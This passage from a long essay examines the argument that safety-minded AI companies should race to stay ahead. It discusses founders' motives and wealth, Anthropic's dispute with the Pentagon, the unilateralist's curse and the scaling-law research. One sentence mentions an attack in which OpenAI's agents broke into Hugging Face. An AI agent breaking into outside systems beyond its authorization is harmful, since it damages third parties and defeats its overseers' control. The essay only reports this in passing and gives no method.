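Defenders, including Karnofsky and Anthropic, reply that a company that stops alone achieves almost nothing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation a trap. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

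The two-lab example supports this reply when the rival is certain to race. If the labs are alike, one lab working steadily lowers the real risk only from 15 to 14.5 per cent. If the rival really is worse by 20 points, this raises the risk from 25 to 32.5 per cent. But if the labs are alike and the rival would slow down in response, the real risk falls from 15 to 10 per cent.

The reply holds only when rivals would go just as fast whatever the company did. Even then, it is a reason not to stop alone. It gives the company no reason to reject a joint slowdown that it can verify, or to stop looking for one.

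By late 2026 there were some signs that the largest American developers might respond to one another. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) lists Pachocki and other senior OpenAI figures among the signatories, and quotes Anthropic's statement that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Coxon himself thought that the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had made agreements among American companies more feasible, though he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race.

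Signing a letter or welcoming an essay is easy. Nolan reports that on 28 August, between the letter and Amodei's essay, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Zarkesh was more impressed when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. OpenAI did this with no assurance that anyone would do the same, and the figures could give companies a rough shared measure of the pace of progress.

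But Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may also have expected a limit based on that measure to suit it better than its rivals. Any other measure would favour somebody too. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic's people will find reasonable objections to almost every proposal, and may not be able to tell which objections come from a wish to stay ahead.

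## The objection that the argument serves those who make it

Racing to the front can make the founders of AI companies rich and famous, and it gives them some of the most interesting work in the world, so a founder who says that duty requires it invites suspicion. But critics who call the lead argument self-serving may mean several things. Some think the founders don't believe it, while others think they believe it only because it suits them. It is also possible that nobody is lying or fooling themselves, and that people who reject the argument never end up running such companies.

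### Insincerity, bias and selection

If the founders are insincere, their talk of danger is a sales pitch that helps persuade investors the product is powerful and lets worried engineers join with a clear conscience. The best evidence of insincerity would be private messages that contradict the founders' public statements, but those that have come out so far mostly match them. Altman's email to Musk in May 2015 made much the same case as OpenAI's announcement seven months later, though he was writing to a rich man who feared AI and whose backing he wanted. Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that his colleagues' fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt", and Axios reports that he left before any of his equity there vested.

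Another test is whether founders change their message to suit the audience. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Amodei compared AI models to cars and airplanes when he testified to Congress. They find this disingenuous, given how high he rates the chance of catastrophe. But Amodei also gave his estimate in public, so he wasn't hiding it. He may still have chosen gentler words for people who could regulate him.

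Bias is harder to detect than dishonesty, because a biased founder believes the argument and will make it in private too. Signs of bias would be that a founder's conclusions change with his interests, and that equally informed people with no stake reach different ones. Zarkesh describes Anthropic moving from doubts about capabilities research to enthusiasm for it, which fits this pattern. The shift could also be an unbiased response to competition, which grew much fiercer in the same years. It would be hard to accuse founders of bias if they had written down in advance what would make them stop, and then stopped when it happened.

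Selection could explain why the heads of AI companies accept the lead argument, even if none of them is at fault. Suppose a hundred people had the skill and backing to start an AI company, and ninety-five decided that it would do more harm than good. The other five start companies. A journalist who interviewed the heads of all the AI companies would find that they all accepted the argument, but would not learn that most people who had considered it said no. The same thing happens inside a company when employees who lose faith in the plan leave. Testing for selection would require finding the ninety-five, who are hard to count because they went on to do other things. They may have been wrong, but the agreement of the five is not evidence of that.

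### What the founders stand to gain

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed how much money its founders have at stake. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Each of the seven co-founders kept between 237 and 241 million shares. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this made each of them worth roughly $20 billion at the second day's price of about $85. Each also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. The price has swung widely, and a $1 change alters the value of each founder's shares by about $240 million. Musk has a comparable interest in another AI developer, xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in its own listing that summer.

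The Anthropic founders have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing with the regulator, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give, and Canelakes notes that they may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year. If they keep the pledge, each will still have shares worth about $4 billion at the second-day price.

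There is some reason to think they mean it. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells a story from Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, about a car ride he and Amodei spent discussing which charities did the most good when both were doctoral students. Kaplan joked that they had "so much largesse" to hand out.

The pledge is a good answer to the charge that the founders want to live like billionaires, but not to the broader worry about bias. A founder who plans to give away $16 billion still has a reason to want the shares to rise, and a more respectable one, because the extra money would go to good causes. Anthropic has built the same incentive into the company. It has put 5 per cent of its shares into a charitable fund, and its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. About half the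 staff have joined a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge at up to three for one.

The founders can give away their money and still keep their influence, because they control 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes while owning a minority of the shares. Many people would find it harder to give up a say in how such a powerful technology develops than to give up a fortune.

### How people rate their own morals

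In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), the psychologists Tappin and McKay studied how people compare their own morals with other people's. They asked 270 adults to judge how well each of 30 traits described them, how well it described the average person, and how desirable it was. Ten traits concerned morality, such as being honest, fair and principled. Ten concerned sociability, and ten what they call agency, such as being competent and hard-working. Pacific Standard's *We Are Absurdly Confident of Our Superiority* lists some of the traits.

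It can be reasonable to rate yourself above average, because you know much more about yourself than about a stranger, who you might fairly guess is ordinary. According to the public radio station KUNC (2017), Tappin and McKay built a model to work out how much of each person's high self-rating this could justify. They wrote that "virtually all individuals irrationally inflated their moral qualities," rating themselves higher than the model could justify, and they called this illusion uniquely strong.

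University of Notre Dame's *Are your ethics better than average?* describes a study that found the same tendency even among prison inmates, who rated themselves above average on every trait except being law-abiding, where they rated themselves average. *On being better than average in values* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the bias is strongest for qualities that are subjective, abstract, moral and important to the person, a description that fits being careful with a dangerous technology.

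The founders' success may make them more prone to overrate themselves. In *Higher in status, (Even) better-than-average*, Varnum (2015) ran five online studies with 1,357 people and found that those who saw themselves as higher in social status overrated themselves more. But briefly making participants feel more important or powerful had almost no effect, so he could not show that status causes the bias.

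Part of the effect may come from the wording of the questions. According to Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect*, people who hear "average ability" often picture somebody below the middle. If so, many people who say they are better than average are right that they are better than the person they have in mind. The study was about abilities, though, and this explanation may not apply to honesty.

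None of these studies tested founders, and they can't show that any particular founder is wrong, since some people really are more careful than others. The participants compared themselves with an abstract average person, while founders compare themselves with a handful of rivals, some of whom they used to work with. That could make founders' judgement better informed, or it could make them more bitter. The studies do suggest that a founder would probably think her company more principled than its rivals whether or not it was.

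Tappin and McKay's reasoning about strangers raises another problem for the lead argument. If a founder knows little about how a rival handles safety, the sensible guess is that the rival is ordinary. But the argument requires the founder to believe that the rival is much worse than the founder's own lab. In the two-lab example, labs that thought each other only slightly worse had no reason to race.

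### Five companies, each the most careful

The founders' claims undercut one another even if we ignore their psychology. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at most one is right, and someone who knows nothing else about them should give each a 20 per cent chance. If all five would make the claim whether or not it was true, hearing it from one of them leaves that chance at 20 per cent. If the most careful company would always make the claim and the other four would make it only half the time, hearing it raises the chance to a third, so the claim is still probably false.

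A defender could fairly reply that the companies have not all made the same claim. Musk said xAI would be safe because its AI would be curious about the universe, and Safe Superintelligence's founders relied on having no products to rush out. The lead argument also requires a company only to be more careful than whoever would win without it, not the most careful of all, and four of the five companies could truthfully say they were more careful than the fifth.

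This makes the claim easier to satisfy but less reassuring, because a company that is safer than its worst competitor may still be unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares think Anthropic benefits from observers who are "grading on a curve". In a normal industry, they write, nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive admitted to endangering billions of lives. If each company compares itself with the worst of the others, all but the worst can feel justified in racing.

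### What a motive can and cannot prove

Critics who point only to the founders' financial motive have not answered the argument. Founders profit from saying that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it and that a lead can give developers time for safety work, but both claims could still be true.

Motives matter more when outsiders have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can check whether other companies are building powerful AI, but nobody can yet check whether a founder will stop at the dangerous moment, or how careful a company is when no one is watching. On those points the public relies on the founder's judgement, and it is reasonable to discount that judgement when it is worth $20 billion to the founder.

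Costly acts are better evidence of a company's sincerity than words, because a company that doesn't mean what it says has less reason to accept the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the most careful of the five companies would turn down a lucrative but troubling contract 60 per cent of the time, and that each of the others would do so 15 per cent of the time. If one company turns it down, the chance that it is the most careful rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If the others would refuse 40 per cent of the time, because refusing is good publicity, the chance rises only to 27 per cent.

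Some sacrifices are weak evidence against this objection because a company that cared only about keeping its lead might make them too. For example, Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The best-known costly act by an AI company is Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the US military use its models without restriction. Anthropic already did military work. It had signed a partnership in 2024 with Palantir, which sells data software to governments, and a $200 million one in 2025 with the Pentagon. Amodei boasts in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence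 analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

But Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei objected to the surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to the weapons was more limited. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

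Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. The Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to call it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

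The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it had found a replacement.

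Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the label as unlawful retaliation. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a different law by two votes to one. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge warned that any replacement supplier would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a security threat. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and it was still waiting for an answer in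 late November.

### What the refusal cost and what it won

The $200 million contract was small next to the total cost Anthropic claimed. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists what Anthropic's executives told the court. The finance chief thought the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The head of sales to government expected to lose more than $150 million a year from Pentagon contracts alone. One partner had switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which removed more than $100 million in expected sales. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had stalled, and more than 100 business customers had written to express concern. These estimates come from a company that was trying to prove it had been harmed, so they probably lean high.

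The refusal also brought in customers. Harbaugh, in *Anthropic's Ethical Stand Could Be Paying Off*, reports that Claude became the most downloaded free app in America the day after Hegseth cut ties, with more than a million downloads a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. About 850 people signed one letter of support circulating among employees of rival companies, some of whom had reportedly threatened to leave unless their employers adopted the same limits. A former congressman chose Anthropic as the AI supplier for his cybersecurity firm because of its stand.

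In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders conclude that Amodei's stance was admirable but "primarily posturing". They argue that the leading models are so alike that users prefer the best to the tenth best only about six times out of ten, so companies have to compete on brand, and a reputation for morality may be worth more than the lost contracts. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) makes a similar case, and adds that the publicity helped most with technical talent. In the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, a writer who had campaigned for the Pentagon to cancel the contract called the result "a branding coup".

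These critics are right that the refusal can't prove pure motives. But they are judging it partly by what happened afterwards. When Amodei refused, he knew about the threats but could only guess whether people would approve. The new users were mostly on the free app, while the customers who hesitated were businesses with contracts worth millions. The refusal also impressed people because he appeared to be risking a lot, and it would not have moved engineers at rival companies if the risk had looked small.

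The rivals' behaviour is also some evidence that refusing was not obviously good for business. If it had been, OpenAI and xAI might have refused as well, but Fortune (2026) reports that both agreed to Pentagon contracts. OpenAI said its agreement was safer than Anthropic's, although Harbaugh points out that it kept the phrase "all lawful purposes". This evidence is weakened by the fact that Anthropic had already refused, so a second company would have won less praise for refusing and could make more money by taking Anthropic's place.

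On balance, Anthropic's refusal of the contract counts against the view that its founders are insincere, since a purely cynical company would probably have accepted. It is weaker evidence against bias, because sincere people can stand firm on surveillance and still judge their own reasons for racing too generously. Anthropic lost money and a customer by refusing, but it did not have to delay a model. A company could turn down every weapons contract and still be unwilling to let a rival overtake it.

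## The unilateralist's curse and the founding of new AI companies

Sincere and unbiased people can still start too many AI companies. Only those who like the idea of founding one go ahead, so if everyone misjudges the idea a little, the founders will tend to be people who judged it too favorably. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can do something that affects everybody, it happens too often, because the most optimistic of them decides.

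### How the curse works

In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, decided that a few "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and would have done so even if every other landowner had thought the rabbits were a terrible idea.

A similar problem occurs in auctions. Each bidder estimates what the item is worth and the highest estimate wins, so the winner has often paid too much. Bostrom and colleagues applied this idea to people who want to do good. They imagine *N* people, each of whom wants to act only if the act would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the act's true value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and is independent of everyone else's error. Each person acts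 if their own estimate is above zero.

Suppose the act is harmful, and let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly thinks it good. The act fails to happen only if all *N* people judge it correctly, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. So the chance that somebody acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a person approves the act only if their error is above +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 29 per cent with two people, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. People in larger groups are no more careless than a person deciding alone, but the chance rises because one person's mistake is enough for the act to go ahead.

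Pessimistic mistakes don't cancel optimistic ones, because four people who are too pessimistic can't stop a fifth from acting. If the true value is +1, at least one of five people is almost certain to act. The danger is greatest for ideas that are hard to judge. In a group of five, an act whose true value is −3 happens less than 1 per cent of the time, while an act whose value is just below zero happens 97 per cent of the time.

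### Founding a company as a unilateral act

In AI, the people who can act are those who could recruit researchers able to build a frontier system and find someone to pay for it. It is hard to say how many there are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. Most of those 72 programmes could never have paid for frontier training. But if each had a 3 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 89 per cent.

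Each would-be founder has to estimate what one more frontier developer would be worth to humanity. The benefits might include safety research and a more careful company in the lead. The harms include shorter leads for everyone else and faster progress towards dangerous systems. Both depend on how rivals will respond over many years, and there is little past experience to go on. Wider disagreement makes the curse worse, and *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), points out that people with little data about a rare disaster must rely on theory and can therefore reach very different conclusions.

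Founders are especially likely to misjudge a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom et al. credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. He was sincere, and his argument was much the same as that of a founder who enters the AI race for fear of somebody worse.

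Investors are a weak second check on bad ideas when there are many of them, because a founder needs only one to say yes. Suppose that five teams are thinking of founding a company whose true value is −1, and that each team and each investor wrongly approves it 16 per cent of the time. If only one investor could pay, the company would get started 9 per cent of the time, because at least one team and the investor would both have to be wrong. If twenty investors could pay, the chance that at least one approves would be 97 per cent, and the company would get started 56 per cent of the time, almost as often as if no investor had looked at it.

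These figures assume people make mistakes independently, but founders of AI companies do not. They read many of the same essays and know one another. If half of the variation in people's errors came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five acts on the bad idea would fall from 58 to 41 per cent. If they all made the same error, the chance would be 16 per cent, the same as for one person.

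But people who share their sources can also share a bias. If everybody overrates the idea by 1, each approves it half the time, and the chance that at least one of five acts rises to 97 per cent. A vote would not solve this, since a majority would also approve the bad idea half the time.

### Jaan Tallinn's two minds

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invests in AI companies because he thinks the technology is a threat. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, based on a 2023 interview, reports that he was an early backer and board member of DeepMind and had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He hoped to "displace money that doesn't care". He became concerned about AI through Yudkowsky, whose research institute also introduced him to Dario Amodei. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start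 a company, he contacted him immediately, and he later led Anthropic's $124 million first round.

Tallinn was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He weighed that risk and judged the company worth backing. The unilateralist's curse arises from judgements like this.

He invested partly because of who else would pay. If careless investors were ready to fund Anthropic, his refusal would not have prevented it, and taking part gave him some influence. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run Yudkowsky's institute, to join the board. But other investors could reason the same way. If ten of them each think the rest will pay, all ten may fund a company that none of them thinks the world needs.

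By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, his own nonprofit, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. He still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

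In April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, Tallinn said Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind and then, at some point, stop and use the lead to work on safety. According to Tallinn, this "didn't work" once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI. People and ideas move between the companies so easily that none of them is far ahead. Nobody can know whether Hassabis would have stopped, but if this account is right, each new company, including one Tallinn funded, made it less likely that anyone would find out.

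He also told the podcast that he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Asked about efforts to make AI safer, he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be confident of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good. People with this uncertainty are estimating a value that may be close to zero, where the curse is strongest.

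### What the remedies would have asked of founders

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do this, and the table compares some of them for five people whose errors are independent, as in the first example.

| Rule | A bad act (value −1) happens | A good act (value +1) happens |
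|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |

It doesn't matter much how the group chooses the one person who decides. Bostrom and colleagues suggest letting the tallest person decide, though they acknowledge that groups are unlikely to adopt this rule.

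The simplest remedy is to talk before acting. Altman and Musk could have put their case to Hassabis before they founded OpenAI in 2015. But talking may have helped cause the problem, since by Mallaby's account Musk used what he had heard at a meeting of DeepMind's safety board to help set up a competitor. Even without that, discussion might not have settled the matter, because OpenAI's founders did not trust Hassabis with AGI, and more facts about the technology would not have changed that. Anthropic's founders argued with OpenAI's leaders and failed to agree before they started their company in 2021. Bostrom and colleagues expect such disagreements to be common, even when everyone has the same information.

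Voting does best in the table, but somebody has to decide who votes. A vote limited to those able to start an AI company would exclude people who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means. Incumbents also have an interest in the result. DeepMind in 2015 and OpenAI in 2021 would have been voting on whether to accept a new competitor, and in 2021 that competitor was hiring from OpenAI. A vote open to everyone AI might affect would be hard to hold.

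Bostrom and colleagues suggest a substitute that doesn't require a meeting, which is to act only if you think a majority of those who could act would approve. Altman could have tried this in 2015 by asking himself what Hassabis, Legg and other leading researchers would say. He might have guessed wrong, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. But even a rough guess would help if it made the most enthusiastic person notice that the others were less keen.

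People can also defer to an institution. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. Founders of AI companies had no such body to defer to in 2015 or 2021. Their backers could have created one by promising to fund only companies that a joint panel approved. But careless investors would not have joined, and Tallinn invested to displace them.

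The remaining remedy is for each person to discount their own optimism. A careful bidder at an auction works out what the item is worth on the assumption that everyone else has bid less. In the same way, Tallinn in 2021 could have asked whether Anthropic would still look good if he were the most enthusiastic of all the people who might lead the funding round. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before someone acts on it, when an act is as likely to be good as bad and people's errors are as large as the differences between acts. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1.

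Because more people could have founded an AI company in 2021 than in 2015, a founder then would have needed to think the company clearly good for the world, not just slightly better than not starting it.

This rule treats other people's inaction as a sign that they considered the idea and rejected it. But many people who could have started an AI company probably never thought about it, or preferred a safe job. A founder can infer very little from their inaction, so the right discount is smaller than the calculation suggests. A founder learns more from people who looked closely at the plan and said no.

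### Has acting alone mostly been good?

In his published reply, Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks society usually copes with the curse. A chemist who finds a promising drug should pass it on for testing even if it may have side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Most new businesses are probably bad ideas, but a market economy still benefits from encouraging people to start them. The curse is a good reason for individual entrepreneurs to be cautious, but a poor reason to oppose entrepreneurship in general.

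Armstrong thinks this protection fails in three kinds of case: rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. When an ordinary start-up fails, the founders and investors bear most of the loss, but a failed attempt at safe superintelligence could harm everyone, and nobody would catch the mistake later. He also thought that small companies needed to worry less than giants like Google, because governments could more easily regulate their products afterwards. OpenAI was small when it began, so a company's size at its founding may be a poor guide to how much it should worry.

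*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that people acting alone have mostly done good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues had raised this problem themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and whose colleagues would probably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past pressure to conform was so strong that a little extra boldness helped.

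That second point counts against the founders of AI companies. Ellsberg risked prison, and Tubman risked her life. A researcher who leaves a laboratory to found a rival can expect praise and a great deal of money, so little deters the overconfident. The main barrier is the cost of training, which limits the number of possible founders, but those who can afford it may be as mistaken as those who can't.

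### Founders who want different things

In the model, everyone wants what is best for all, but founders may also want money, fame or control. Suppose that each of five people counts the personal gain from founding the company as an extra 0.5 in its favour. Each now approves the bad idea 31 per cent of the time instead of 16, and the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58 to 84 per cent. The curse still holds and gets worse, although part of the increase is ordinary self-interest. Self-interest weakens the remedies more, because they depend on people wanting to follow them.

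The unilateralist's curse is harder to apply when founders sincerely disagree about what is good. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that we then can't conclude that people act alone "too often", because that judgment needs a standard everyone shares. Galileo and the Church, for instance, had different ideas of the common good. The founders who feared that Hassabis would have too much power were partly disagreeing about who should control AGI, and averaging their estimates would not settle that. But they all said they wanted to avoid a catastrophe, and the model still applies to that shared aim.

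### When it matters who founds the company

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever does it, whereas founders claim that who does it matters a great deal. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds this claim into a model of two players racing to deploy AGI. He calls the result the "Savior's Trap", and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who justify going faster by their belief that they are safer.

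If a catastrophe would harm both players by the same amount, *D*, whoever caused it, and both are equally careful, the size of *D* does not affect the decision to deploy first, because it adds the same expected loss to winning and to losing. But a player who believes her own system is more likely to be safe than her rival's sees an extra gain in winning, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium.

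Suppose that deployment costs 50, and that a player thinks her own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and her rival's has a 60 per cent chance. If she thought both systems were equally safe, at 80 per cent, she would want to deploy first once AGI was worth more than 62.5. Because she thinks her rival's is less safe, the threshold falls as *D*, the loss from a catastrophe, rises. It is 37.5 when *D* is 100 and 12.5 when *D* is 200, and at 250 she would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Among players who think their own system is safer, those who fear a catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to deploy first.

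Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but they differ. The curse arises because, among many people, the most mistaken is the one who acts. Tan's argument needs only two players, and one of them may be right, as in the two-lab example.

The curse can still operate when the value of founding a company depends on who founds it. The person who goes ahead will tend to be the one who most overrates her own care relative to her rivals'. People already tend to overrate their own morals, so their judgments of their own care may be less reliable than their judgments of things outside themselves.

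### When somebody else would have done it

A new company may matter less if another would soon have taken its place. Suppose that four-fifths of the harm would have happened anyway, so that the true value of founding the company is −0.2 instead of −1. The smaller harm is harder to detect, and the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead rises from 58 to 93 per cent. But the mistake also does less damage, so the expected harm falls from 0.58 to 0.19. The curse still holds as a claim about how often people act, but it matters much less.

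The harm from new companies may also add up. Bostrom and colleagues ask only whether at least one person acts, because one release of rabbits is enough. In a race, each new rival can shorten the leads of the others. If ten people each have a 16 per cent chance of wrongly founding a company, they will found 1.6 companies on average, and each one adds to the harm. Whether the first new company does most of the harm or each one adds more depends on how fast the existing companies would have moved without the new one.

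### Closing a company down

Founders can also undo some of what they have done by closing the company, merging it or giving up frontier work. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when people can reverse an act, but they warn that the bad effects may occur before anyone notices and that undoing them uses up resources.

Much of an AI company's effect would remain after it closed. Its researchers would still have their knowledge, and rivals who sped up to compete with it would not necessarily slow down again. The company also acquires employees, customers and shareholders who want it to continue. The decision to close would often fall to the founder, whose optimism started the company, and she would need stronger evidence than most people to change her mind. A founder could guard against this by giving outsiders the power to close the company, if she did so before anyone had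 much to lose.

### When refusing is the mistake

The curse also works in reverse, because when a good act needs everybody's consent, the most pessimistic person decides. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he has to stay. If five people must all agree to something whose true value is +1, and each wrongly refuses 16 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it fails 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to discount their pessimism.

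Refusing to found an AI company can be an error of this kind. Suppose that a careful company would do good, but needs a particular scientist, a particular manager and a particular investor. Any of them could prevent it by being too pessimistic. A would-be founder should therefore ask whether others could do the same thing without her. If many could, and they considered it and declined, that is a warning. If she is the only person able to do it, the curse does not apply in either direction. She may still be wrong, but she is no more likely to err towards acting than against it. Tallinn was probably easier to replace as an investor than Amodei was as a founder, so the warning applied more to Tallinn.

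The reverse problem, in which a single party can block a good action, matters even more for a joint slowdown, which works only if every frontier developer agrees to it. If each of five developers independently and wrongly refuses a good agreement 16 per cent of the time, the agreement fails 58 per cent of the time. With a sixth developer, it fails 65 per cent of the time. Someone who starts a new company to make AI safer also adds a party that can block an agreement, even if she never intends to use that power.

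## Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

One more AI company does little harm if the others would have gone just as fast without it. Critics of the lead argument think the others would have gone slower. They say people who feared AI worked out how to build powerful systems and then set off the competition to build them. They apply this criticism to OpenAI's founding in 2015, the research that Anthropic's future founders did there, and Anthropic's products since 2021.

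A company can speed up its rivals by publishing results they copy, by attracting money and people that would otherwise have gone into some other business, or by releasing products that alarm rivals into releasing theirs sooner. The revenue from those products also pays for the company's next model.

### Scaling at OpenAI

In 2019 nobody knew how much language models would improve if developers simply made them bigger. Anthropic recalls that logical reasoning and long-term memory both looked like possible "walls". That year several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, developed what they called scaling laws.

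*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) showed that a language model's loss, or prediction error, falls along a power law as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Each tenfold increase therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper advised developers with a fixed budget to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of data and stop well before it has finished learning. Four of its authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

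The same team led the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier. According to accounts of the period, Amodei urged OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible and then hold the model back, a small-scale version of the lead argument. But OpenAI made its method public and, in June, began offering access to the model.

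DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Meta made a model as good as GPT-3 openly available after 23 months. The seven-month gap suggests that DeepMind was already working on such a model when GPT-3 was published. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Rethink Priorities that work on larger language models started soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 added a push. Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI, so a safety researcher may have brought the idea to DeepMind before GPT-3 was published.

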